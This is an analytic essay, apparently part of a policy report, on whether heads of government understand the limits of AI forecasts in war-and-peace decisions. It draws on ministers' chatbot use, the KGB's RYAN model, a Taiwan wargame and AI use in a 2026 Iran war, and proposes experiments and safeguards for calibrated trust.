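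Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed 111 specialists, most of whom had worked for the US government, for *AI and the Future of National Security*. The respondents ranked decision support among the largest military opportunities for AI and saw the workforce's limited understanding of AI as one of the main constraints. These are opinions about other people's understanding, and the survey did not test the respondents' own.

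### What is known about sitting leaders

Public evidence about how heads of government use AI is very limited, and most of it comes from interviews and spokespeople. The clearest case is Ulf Kristersson, who as Sweden's prime minister told the newspaper Dagens Industri in August 2025 that he used AI tools quite often for a second opinion. *AI in government?* (Thanh Danh, 2025) quotes the questions he had in mind: "What have others done? And should we think the complete opposite?"

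The second question is good by Friedman's standards because it is a way to look for reasons a belief might be false. But a chatbot will usually produce an argument for the opposite view if asked, whether or not that view is likely to be right. It is unclear from Kristersson's remarks whether the answers changed his mind or how he judged them. *Sweden's prime minister uses ChatGPT. How else are governments using chatbots?* (Min, 2025) describes the public backlash to his admission. The backlash may have made other leaders less willing to discuss their own use of chatbots.

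His spokesperson said he did not enter sensitive information, according to UNN's *We didn't vote for ChatGPT*. This is sensible for security, but it means the model would lack the secret intelligence that an assessment of a rival might depend on. Using a public chatbot for domestic policy would also teach a leader little about how often a classified system's assessments of foreign governments are wrong.

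Even within one country, ministers differ in how they use chatbots. Tech.eu's *AI minister shuns ChatGPT for ministerial business* (June 2026) reported that Britain's technology secretary and AI minister did not personally use chatbots for ministerial business. The previous technology secretary, Peter Kyle, had asked ChatGPT for policy advice and for podcasts to appear on.

It can be hard to tell even whether a minister uses AI. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, has said he spends one to two hours a day with chatbots to structure his thinking. *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* (Marsh, 2026) reports that his ministry gave a different account in reply to a freedom of information request from the campaign group AlgorithmWatch. Part of the difficulty is that it is often unclear what counts as official use.

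None of these ministers was describing a decision about war. How much leaders use AI themselves is also a poor guide to how much it influences them, because AI may have helped write the intelligence they read. The second condition depends on whether leaders know how often the systems behind their briefings are wrong about rival governments, and whether they rely on those systems accordingly. No public study appears to have measured this for any head of government.

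Friedman found overconfidence in every group he surveyed, military and civilian, which is some reason to expect it in leaders too. His results cannot show how overconfident a president would be. Leaders may be less overconfident than the people he surveyed if years of hard decisions taught them caution, or more so if sounding certain helped them reach the top. The cadet study is even weaker evidence about leaders, because its participants were about 23 and had not yet become officers.

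### A direct test of calibrated trust

The bargaining experiment with human teams would show whether advice leads to more settlements. A simpler study could test whether officials rely on a model as much as its record warrants.

Friedman has shown that war colleges will cooperate with this kind of research if their students get useful feedback. Researchers could ask similar groups, along with former ministers and ambassadors, to predict how governments will respond to real moves in current disputes. One question might be whether a state will release a detained ship within a month if its neighbour imposes sanctions. Each participant would give a probability, see an AI model's forecast and then give a revised probability. Neither the model nor the participants could look up the answers, because the outcomes would not be known yet.

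The main measure would be how far officials move towards the model's estimate. Suppose an official starts at 90 per cent, the model gives 40, and the official settles on 80. The official has moved 10 of the 50 points between the two estimates, or 20 per cent of the way. Once the results were known, the researchers could calculate how far officials should have moved to get the best scores on each kind of question.

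Officials with calibrated trust would move their estimates further towards the model's on some questions than on others. In the test on the war with Iran, models were more reliable about economics and logistics than about political signals. An official who understood this would give the model's advice more weight on the effect of sanctions than on whether a leader was bluffing. An official who moved 20 per cent of the way every time would not be using the model's record, even if 20 per cent was right on average.

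The researchers would randomly divide participants into three groups. One would see only the forecasts, another would also see the model's overall record, and the third would see its record on each kind of question. Comparing the groups would show whether leaders need detailed error rates or a single figure is enough. The researchers should also compare the officials' revised forecasts with the model's own. If the officials' forecasts were worse, their changes would be making the advice less accurate.

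If seeing the detailed record helped about as much as Friedman's two minutes of training, an experiment would need roughly 240 people in each condition for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Friedman's groups averaged 100 officials, so seven or eight groups of that size would be enough. Few studies of people at this level have been so large. The CSIS wargame on a rival's AI, for example, had 29 players.

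Heads of government are too few for an experiment like this, but a government could collect the same information while its leaders work. The leader and senior ministers would write down their estimates of the probability that a rival would back down, once before reading an AI-assisted assessment and again afterwards. An independent office would score both sets of estimates when the outcome was known. The study of Canadian intelligence forecasts shows that researchers can score large numbers of sensitive judgements.

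Scoring leaders' predictions would probably be harder politically than methodologically. Friedman notes that US intelligence agencies have traditionally resisted collecting data on their own accuracy because they feared it would expose analysts to excessive criticism. A president would have at least as much reason to worry about a record of wrong predictions. Keeping the scores private might persuade some leaders to take part, and it would still give them the feedback that the officials Friedman studied had never had. But outsiders would then have no way to know whether leaders understood the models' limits.

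## Whether leaders can keep a model's limits in view during a crisis

A leader may learn before a crisis that a model predicts trade disputes well and threats of war badly. That knowledge helps only if the leader remembers it when a forecast arrives during the crisis. By then several people will have summarised the forecast, advisers may be reluctant to question it, and there may be little time to ask where it came from.

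### How a forecast loses its caveats

Suppose that in the tough-or-soft game A wants to know whether B would accept the larger demand, 90. An analyst consults a model, which gives a 70 per cent chance that B would. The analyst knows that the model's 70 per cent forecasts have come true about 70 per cent of the time in routine disputes, but only three out of nine times in grave crises. The model's newest information about B's leaders is five days old.

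The analyst puts all of this into a two-page note. An editor with room for two sentences in the morning summary keeps the 70 per cent and moves the record to an annex. The official who briefs the leader says that B will probably back down. By evening, a minister is telling colleagues that the intelligence agencies expect B to back down. Each person has fairly summarised the version they received.

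The missing record would have changed A's decision. In this game, A should make the larger demand only when the chance of acceptance is above 37.5 per cent, so it should demand 90 if the chance is 70 per cent but 65 if it is one in three. Nine cases are not many, but if the forecasts were right 70 per cent of the time in grave crises, a record this poor would occur only about one time in forty.

The minister's version also leaves out the size of the demand. The forecast was about a demand for 90, and even a soft B will fight rather than accept a demand for 95. If the discussion moves to a slightly larger demand, someone who has heard only that B will back down can't tell that the forecast no longer applies.

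### A Taiwan exercise with an AI adviser

A leader could recover lost caveats by asking about them, as participants did in the Carnegie Endowment's Taiwan exercise, which Johnson cited as a case of AI slowing decisions. Chivvis and Kavanagh describe the exercise in *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis* (2024). They gathered experts on technology and the region to work through a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, and offered them a hypothetical AI assistant that could propose military actions and explain the likely consequences.

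The experts immediately wanted to know more about the system and why it made its recommendations. They also wanted to compare its advice with that of the people around the table, so they treated the AI as another source of advice that they needed reasons to trust. This took time, and it is close to meeting the second condition, that leaders understand the models' limits.

The exercise is encouraging but weak evidence about leaders. Chivvis and Kavanagh don't say how many experts took part, and they had no comparison group. Technology specialists are more likely than most ministers to ask how a system works. The assistant was also imaginary, so the experts did not face fluent advice from a system that had been right all week.

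Chivvis and Kavanagh think AI could either break up or worsen groupthink, the tendency of a group to suppress doubts for the sake of agreement. An AI assistant could raise options nobody had considered. But one expert compared having an AI at the meeting to having Henry Kissinger there, and junior analysts might hesitate to contradict either.

Groupthink is harmful because it removes independent checks. Suppose each of five advisers has a 30 per cent chance of noticing that a forecast is wrong. If they check separately, the chance that at least one notices is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 per cent. If four of them assume the model is right and only one checks, the chance falls to 30 per cent. The meeting looks the same either way, because five advisers attend and raise no objections to most forecasts.

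The agency that supplies the AI may also matter. Chivvis and Kavanagh expect the best-funded departments to build the most capable systems, which in the United States could give the Defense Department more influence in a crisis. The generals' advice and the AI output a president receives might then both reflect a military view.

AI could also weaken the group long before a crisis. Analysts who always start from a model's draft get less practice at judging a foreign government for themselves, and after some years they may be unable to tell when the draft is wrong. In the mammogram experiment, very experienced readers resisted wrong suggestions much better than beginners did, which suggests that analysts who never gain comparable experience may be worse at resisting a model's errors. No published study seems to have measured this loss among intelligence analysts. An agency could check for it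 by having analysts write some assessments without the model every year and scoring them.

### The KGB's computer model

In the early 1980s, Soviet leaders regularly received a computer model's assessments of the danger of an American attack. The KGB, the Soviet security service, developed the model in the mid-1970s and began using it in 1979. It was called RYAN or VRYAN, from the Russian for a surprise nuclear missile attack. The name also referred to a wider effort by KGB officers abroad to look for signs that such an attack was coming.

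Much of the public account of the model comes from *The Soviet "War Scare"* (President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, 1990). The board, which advises the US president on intelligence, read hundreds of documents and held more than 75 interviews with American and British officials. The US government released the report in 2015 with many passages blacked out.

According to the board, the model held 40,000 weighted pieces of data. The data reportedly reflected the military, political and economic factors that Soviet experts thought had been decisive in the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered new data, and the state planning committee supplied secret figures on the budget, labour and natural resources. The model gave the United States a fixed score of 100 and scored the Soviet Union relative to that.

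| Soviet score | Meaning for the programme's experts |
|---|---|
| 70 | A desirable margin of safety |
| 60 | Safe against an American first strike |
| 45 | The model's result by 1984 |
| 40 | Critical threshold |

If the score fell below 40, the KGB and the military would tell the political leadership that they could not guarantee the country's security. The board also repeats a claim, whose source is blacked out, that the Soviet Union would then attack first within a few weeks.

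The model measured relative power, but its users wanted to know whether the United States would attack. KGB analysts connected the two by assuming that an America with decisive superiority might be tempted to strike. They could not use the score to test this assumption. A stagnating Soviet economy would have lowered the score even if American intentions had not changed, so the model could have been accurate about power and still badly misleading about the danger of an attack.

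A single score also does not show how uncertain it is. A fall of only 11 per cent would have taken the score from 45 to the threshold of 40, and the total depended on thousands of weights chosen by people. Slightly different weights for oil reserves and tank divisions might have put the Soviet Union safely above the threshold or already below it.

The wider RYAN effort also had problems with its evidence. A monograph by the CIA (1997) found that the KGB abandoned its usual caution in collecting warning signs, and that memories of Hitler's surprise attack in 1941 influenced the whole operation. American agencies may have accidentally made this worse. The FBI told the board that some double agents had passed on material the Soviets could have interpreted as evidence of plans for a first strike.

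It is unclear how much the model influenced Soviet leaders. The Politburo, the country's top decision-making body, reportedly received monthly assessments based on it. The board suspected these carried weight, because almost all the top leaders had trained as engineers and might have trusted a model that seemed scientific. But it found no evidence that the Politburo had made contingency plans based on the results, and the model was apparently not tied to military plans.

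The Soviet alarm had other sources, including American rearmament and new missiles in Europe. In November 1983, during a NATO exercise called Able Archer that rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons, Soviet forces moved nuclear weapons to delivery units by helicopter and put some aircraft on 30-minute readiness. The board thought Soviet leaders were genuinely worried but found it hard to gauge how much. However, a CIA analysis from December 1983, published by the National Security Archive, concluded that Moscow was "playing up" the danger of war. The archive, a research group that spent 12 years getting the board's report released, acknowledges that policymakers and historians have disagreed vehemently about the episode.

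RYAN shows that a government can build a model to measure one thing and later use it to warn of another, and that top leaders can receive a monthly score without any estimate of how often it is wrong. It is not, however, a proven case of a computer nearly starting a war.

### The American estimates of 1984

American analysts had no such model, but the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board found that their advice lost its uncertainty before it reached the president. In May and August 1984, formal estimates said that analysts strongly believed Soviet leaders did not see a genuine danger of imminent conflict. The board thought the evidence was too weak for such a firm conclusion, because the United States knew very little about how the Kremlin made decisions. When analysts revised their view in 1988, they put the new position in an annex to a closely held assessment that was not meant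 for policymakers.

The board wanted estimates on the gravest questions to give each major interpretation two weights, the probability that it is right and the harm that would follow if the government wrongly rejected it. Its three interpretations of the Soviet alarm were that it was propaganda, that it came from a power struggle in the Kremlin, and that it was real.

Suppose, for illustration, that the three interpretations have chances of 50, 30 and 20 per cent, and that wrongly rejecting them would do harm of 1, 2 and 20 respectively. Multiplying each chance by its harm gives 0.5, 0.6 and 4, so the least likely interpretation deserves the most attention. A leader told only that the alarm was probably propaganda would not learn this.

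An AI system could produce an estimate in this form in minutes. But the board noted that the 1984 estimates, especially the first, had included alternative scenarios, and analysts still explained away whatever didn't fit the main conclusion. The board thought this practice would change only if policymakers insisted on it.

### AI advice in the war with Iran

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026 is the obvious recent crisis to examine for AI advice, but most of the public evidence is about targeting. Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) reports that, according to senior US officials, a system called Maven identified priority targets and helped choose the weapons to use against them. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* reports that more than 13,000 targets were struck in 38 days.

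Some uses came closer to advice. Olson (2026), in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command used Anthropic's Claude for intelligence assessments and to simulate battle scenarios, as well as to identify targets. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* says Maven's tools can create, model and rank courses of action. The Soufan Center (2026), a security research group, noted that details of how the military used Claude for planning and assessments were not public.

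None of this shows that AI advised the president on whether to go to war. A chatbot's guess about the strikes was correct, but the Jerusalem Post pointed out that the guess had not driven the decision and that planners had set the date weeks earlier. Gary Marcus, a critic of generative AI, suggests in *In the Iran war, it looks like AI helped with operations* that flattering answers may have swayed senior officials, but he says only that this is easy to imagine. Alex de Waal wrote his memo with Claude after the war had begun, so it could not have influenced the decision.

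In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), former State Department official Steven Feldstein says that the targeting systems do not address whether striking faster leads to strategic success. He thinks leaders confused speed and scale with victory. If he is right, they took a system's success at one task as evidence about a different and larger question, a mistake similar to the one RYAN invited.

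Senior advisers to Trump bluntly rejected the core of the Israeli prime minister's case for war, according to Just Security, a law and policy site. RUSI's *Missing Intelligence* says that, if American media reports are accurate, political leaders played down assessments of the risks. They could have played down an AI forecast in the same way, even if it had reached them with every caveat intact.

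Leaders who act despite a model's warning have not necessarily misunderstood it. A president told that a long war has a 45 per cent chance may understand the forecast and accept the risk, even if that is a bad decision, or may misunderstand it and plan as if a long war were impossible. The public record on Iran doesn't show which of these happened.

The war also produced a possible example of a lost caveat, though in targeting rather than bargaining. On the first day, a strike killed 156 civilians at a girls' school in Minab. O'Connor cites media reports that blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and overreliance on AI, but the Pentagon has not released its findings. A summary of a forecast can easily leave out how old the underlying information is.

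Leaders may also have to replace a model in a hurry. Hours before the attack, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude after a dispute with Anthropic. Olson writes that the military had built Claude so deeply into its systems that removing it would take months. A replacement would have its own strengths and errors, so what users had learned about Claude's limits might not apply to it.

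### Trust that overshoots and then lags

Experience might solve some of these problems if trust follows the path Horowitz describes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*. In his account, trust is first too high (the automation bias period), then too low (the trust gap period), and finally about right (the calibrated period).

Horowitz's example of excessive trust is a 2003 case in which false confidence in a Patriot missile system's identification of aircraft led to friendly fire. His example of a trust gap is from the American Civil War. Breech-loading and repeating rifles worked well, but leading Union generals preferred the muzzle-loaders they knew, and research suggests that the delay hurt their army's performance. Horowitz stresses that his curve is only notional. Some technologies, such as DVD players, never went through such a cycle, and an early accident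 can turn an organisation against a useful tool.

In an interview for the Texas National Security Review's *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems*, Horowitz says that people rely very little on an algorithm that is no better than a coin toss, but find it hard to challenge one that is right nine times out of ten. He also recommends asking what did the job before the algorithm and how well, since people make mistakes too.

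In crisis bargaining, leaders may be slow to learn how far to trust a model, if they learn at all. Soldiers find out quickly whether a rifle works, but a leader may face only one or two grave crises in a term and may never learn what the rival would have accepted. Models also change every few months. By the time officials have calibrated their trust in one version, they may be using another, so the cycle could keep returning to its early stages. Horowitz suggests that a small trust gap can even be useful in detecting missile attacks, as a hedge against automation bias. In bargaining, the effect of too little trust depends on whether the leader was already inclined to gamble.

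### Training and tested uses

Horowitz sees training and education as an important part of the solution, including for senior policymakers who receive advice from algorithms. Many governments have endorsed this idea in the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023. Under the declaration, states should train personnel who use military AI, or approve its use, so that they "sufficiently understand the capabilities and limitations of those systems". Steene and Jenks (2023) reproduce the text in a paper of the same name and confirm that it covers decision-support systems. Steene helped develop the declaration.

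This clause nearly states the second condition, that leaders understand a model's limits, but the declaration isn't legally binding, and the clause doesn't define "sufficiently" or require a test. Steene and Jenks explain that the personnel it refers to are operators and commanders. A president who reads a briefing written partly with an AI system may not count as using the system or approving its use, so a government could comply fully without training the person who decides on war.

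Sixty countries had endorsed the declaration by the time Horowitz wrote. But in February 2026, the United States and China opted out of a newer declaration on military AI, which only about a third of the countries at a summit accepted, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026).

Steene and Jenks write that understanding a system will reduce automation bias, but the evidence is mixed. In Horowitz and Kahn's survey, people with a little knowledge of AI were more easily swayed than people with none. Friedman's two-minute training helped, but he measured the benefit immediately afterwards, not months later in a crisis.

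The declaration also calls on states to give each system explicit, well-defined uses and to test it within those uses. This remedy is promising because it does not depend on a tired leader remembering the system's limits. Officials could set the software to block questions outside its tested range or to mark its answers to them as untested. Under such a rule, the KGB could have used RYAN to compare economies but not to warn of an attack.

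A strict rule limiting a model to questions on which it has been thoroughly tested would exclude the most valuable ones. Grave crises are too rare for such testing, so a government might have to confine the model to questions such as how soon a rival's army could be ready. The government would be safer from bad advice about the rival's resolve, but it would also give up most of the benefit that supporters of AI advice hope for.

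### Pauses, rehearsals and dissenters

A rule could also require leaders to pause and go through a checklist before acting on a forecast. Whether they would have time depends on the kind of crisis. The board thought Soviet leaders might have had no more than ten minutes to respond to a surprise attack, while a blockade like the one in the Carnegie exercise would leave days or weeks. The Carnegie experts used their pause to ask questions, but nobody has shown that this improved their decisions.

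The tough-or-soft game suggests that the effect of a pause depends on what it is used for and when it applies. Suppose A uses the pause to get a second assessment that is independent of the first and equally accurate (80 per cent). If B is tough 70 per cent of the time, A now makes the larger demand only when both assessments are "soft", and the risk of war falls from 14 per cent to 2.8 per cent (0.7 × 0.2 × 0.2).

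If B is tough only 40 per cent of the time, a second assessment can do harm. When the two assessments disagree, they cancel out, and A goes back to its original belief and gambles on the larger demand. Requiring a second assessment only before the larger demand would avoid this, because A would make the smaller demand after a first result of "tough" without seeking another assessment.

| How often B is tough | Risk of war, one assessment | Second assessment every time | Second assessment only before the larger demand |
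|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 14% | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| 40% | 8% | 14.4% | 8% |

A checklist should therefore require a second assessment before the riskier choice but not before the safer one. If A cared only about its own result, it would prefer a second assessment every time, since that raises its average result in the 40 per cent case from 75.8 to about 77.2. The rule would thus have to bind leaders who would like to ignore it. The benefit also disappears if both assessments rely on the same model.

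Chivvis and Kavanagh recommend hands-on experience with the tools, so that users learn where they work well and where they fall short. Users should practise on the same system that the leader's staff will use. Organisers could plant errors in the forecasts and count how many the leader's team catches. A single exercise would give only a rough estimate of the team's catch rate. If the team caught 10 of 20 errors, its true rate could be anywhere from about 27 to 73 per cent.

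Rehearsal is probably the most useful of these remedies, because only it would show how a particular leader behaves with a particular tool. However, no published study has tested whether it improves how heads of government use AI advice. It also takes many hours of a leader's time, and officials would need to repeat at least part of it after each major update to the tool.

A government could also appoint someone to argue against the model. Britain's defence ministry did something similar after the Iraq war inquiry, with a handbook that encourages staff at any level to challenge a plan. But the record of dissent during the war scare is discouraging. In June 1984, the intelligence officer responsible for warning summarised the worrying evidence in a memo, which the director of the CIA forwarded to the president. The formal estimate in August still repeated May's conclusion almost word for word.

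The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board said it was not asking for more dissent, and remarked that an estimate should not come from a "governmental debating society". A regular dissenter is easy to discount because everyone knows it is that person's job to disagree. With AI advice, a dissenter might be more effective if they brought facts that the others lacked, such as the model's record in grave crises. The dissenter would need access to the model and its test results, and the right to show them to the leader without going through the editor of the morning summary.

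### How a government could show that it meets the second condition

Training certificates and a promise that a human makes the final decision would not be enough to ensure that a leader understands a model's limits during a crisis, because both can be in place while the leader knows only that B will probably back down.

After a crisis, an independent office could check whether the leader was told the model's limits by comparing each AI forecast with what the leader read and heard about it. The office would note whether the leader received the probability, the action it depended on, the model's track record on that kind of question and the age of the information. If the track record reached the leader in only 12 of 40 cases, the government would not meet the condition that leaders understand the model's limits, however well the leader understood AI in general.

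Another experiment would test whether leaders act on a model's track record when they receive it. In rehearsals, some teams would see a 70 per cent forecast along with a record showing that the model's forecasts of that kind come true 70 per cent of the time. Others would see the same forecast with a record showing that such forecasts come true a third of the time. In the tough-or-soft game, the first group should demand 90 and the second 65. If both groups made the same demand, the record would not be affecting their decisions.

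The organisers should then repeat the test late at night, with an hour to decide and a senior minister who has already argued for the larger demand. A team that uses the record in a calm seminar but not under these conditions has not shown that it can keep the model's limits in view during a crisis.

Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that no one checks the answer afterwards, whether it came from a person or a machine. He was talking about military operations, but leaders have even more reason to avoid such checks on decisions about war and peace. No government appears to have published the results of such checks. A government could do so without giving away secrets, because the share of briefings in which a model's record reached the leader would not reveal the forecasts.
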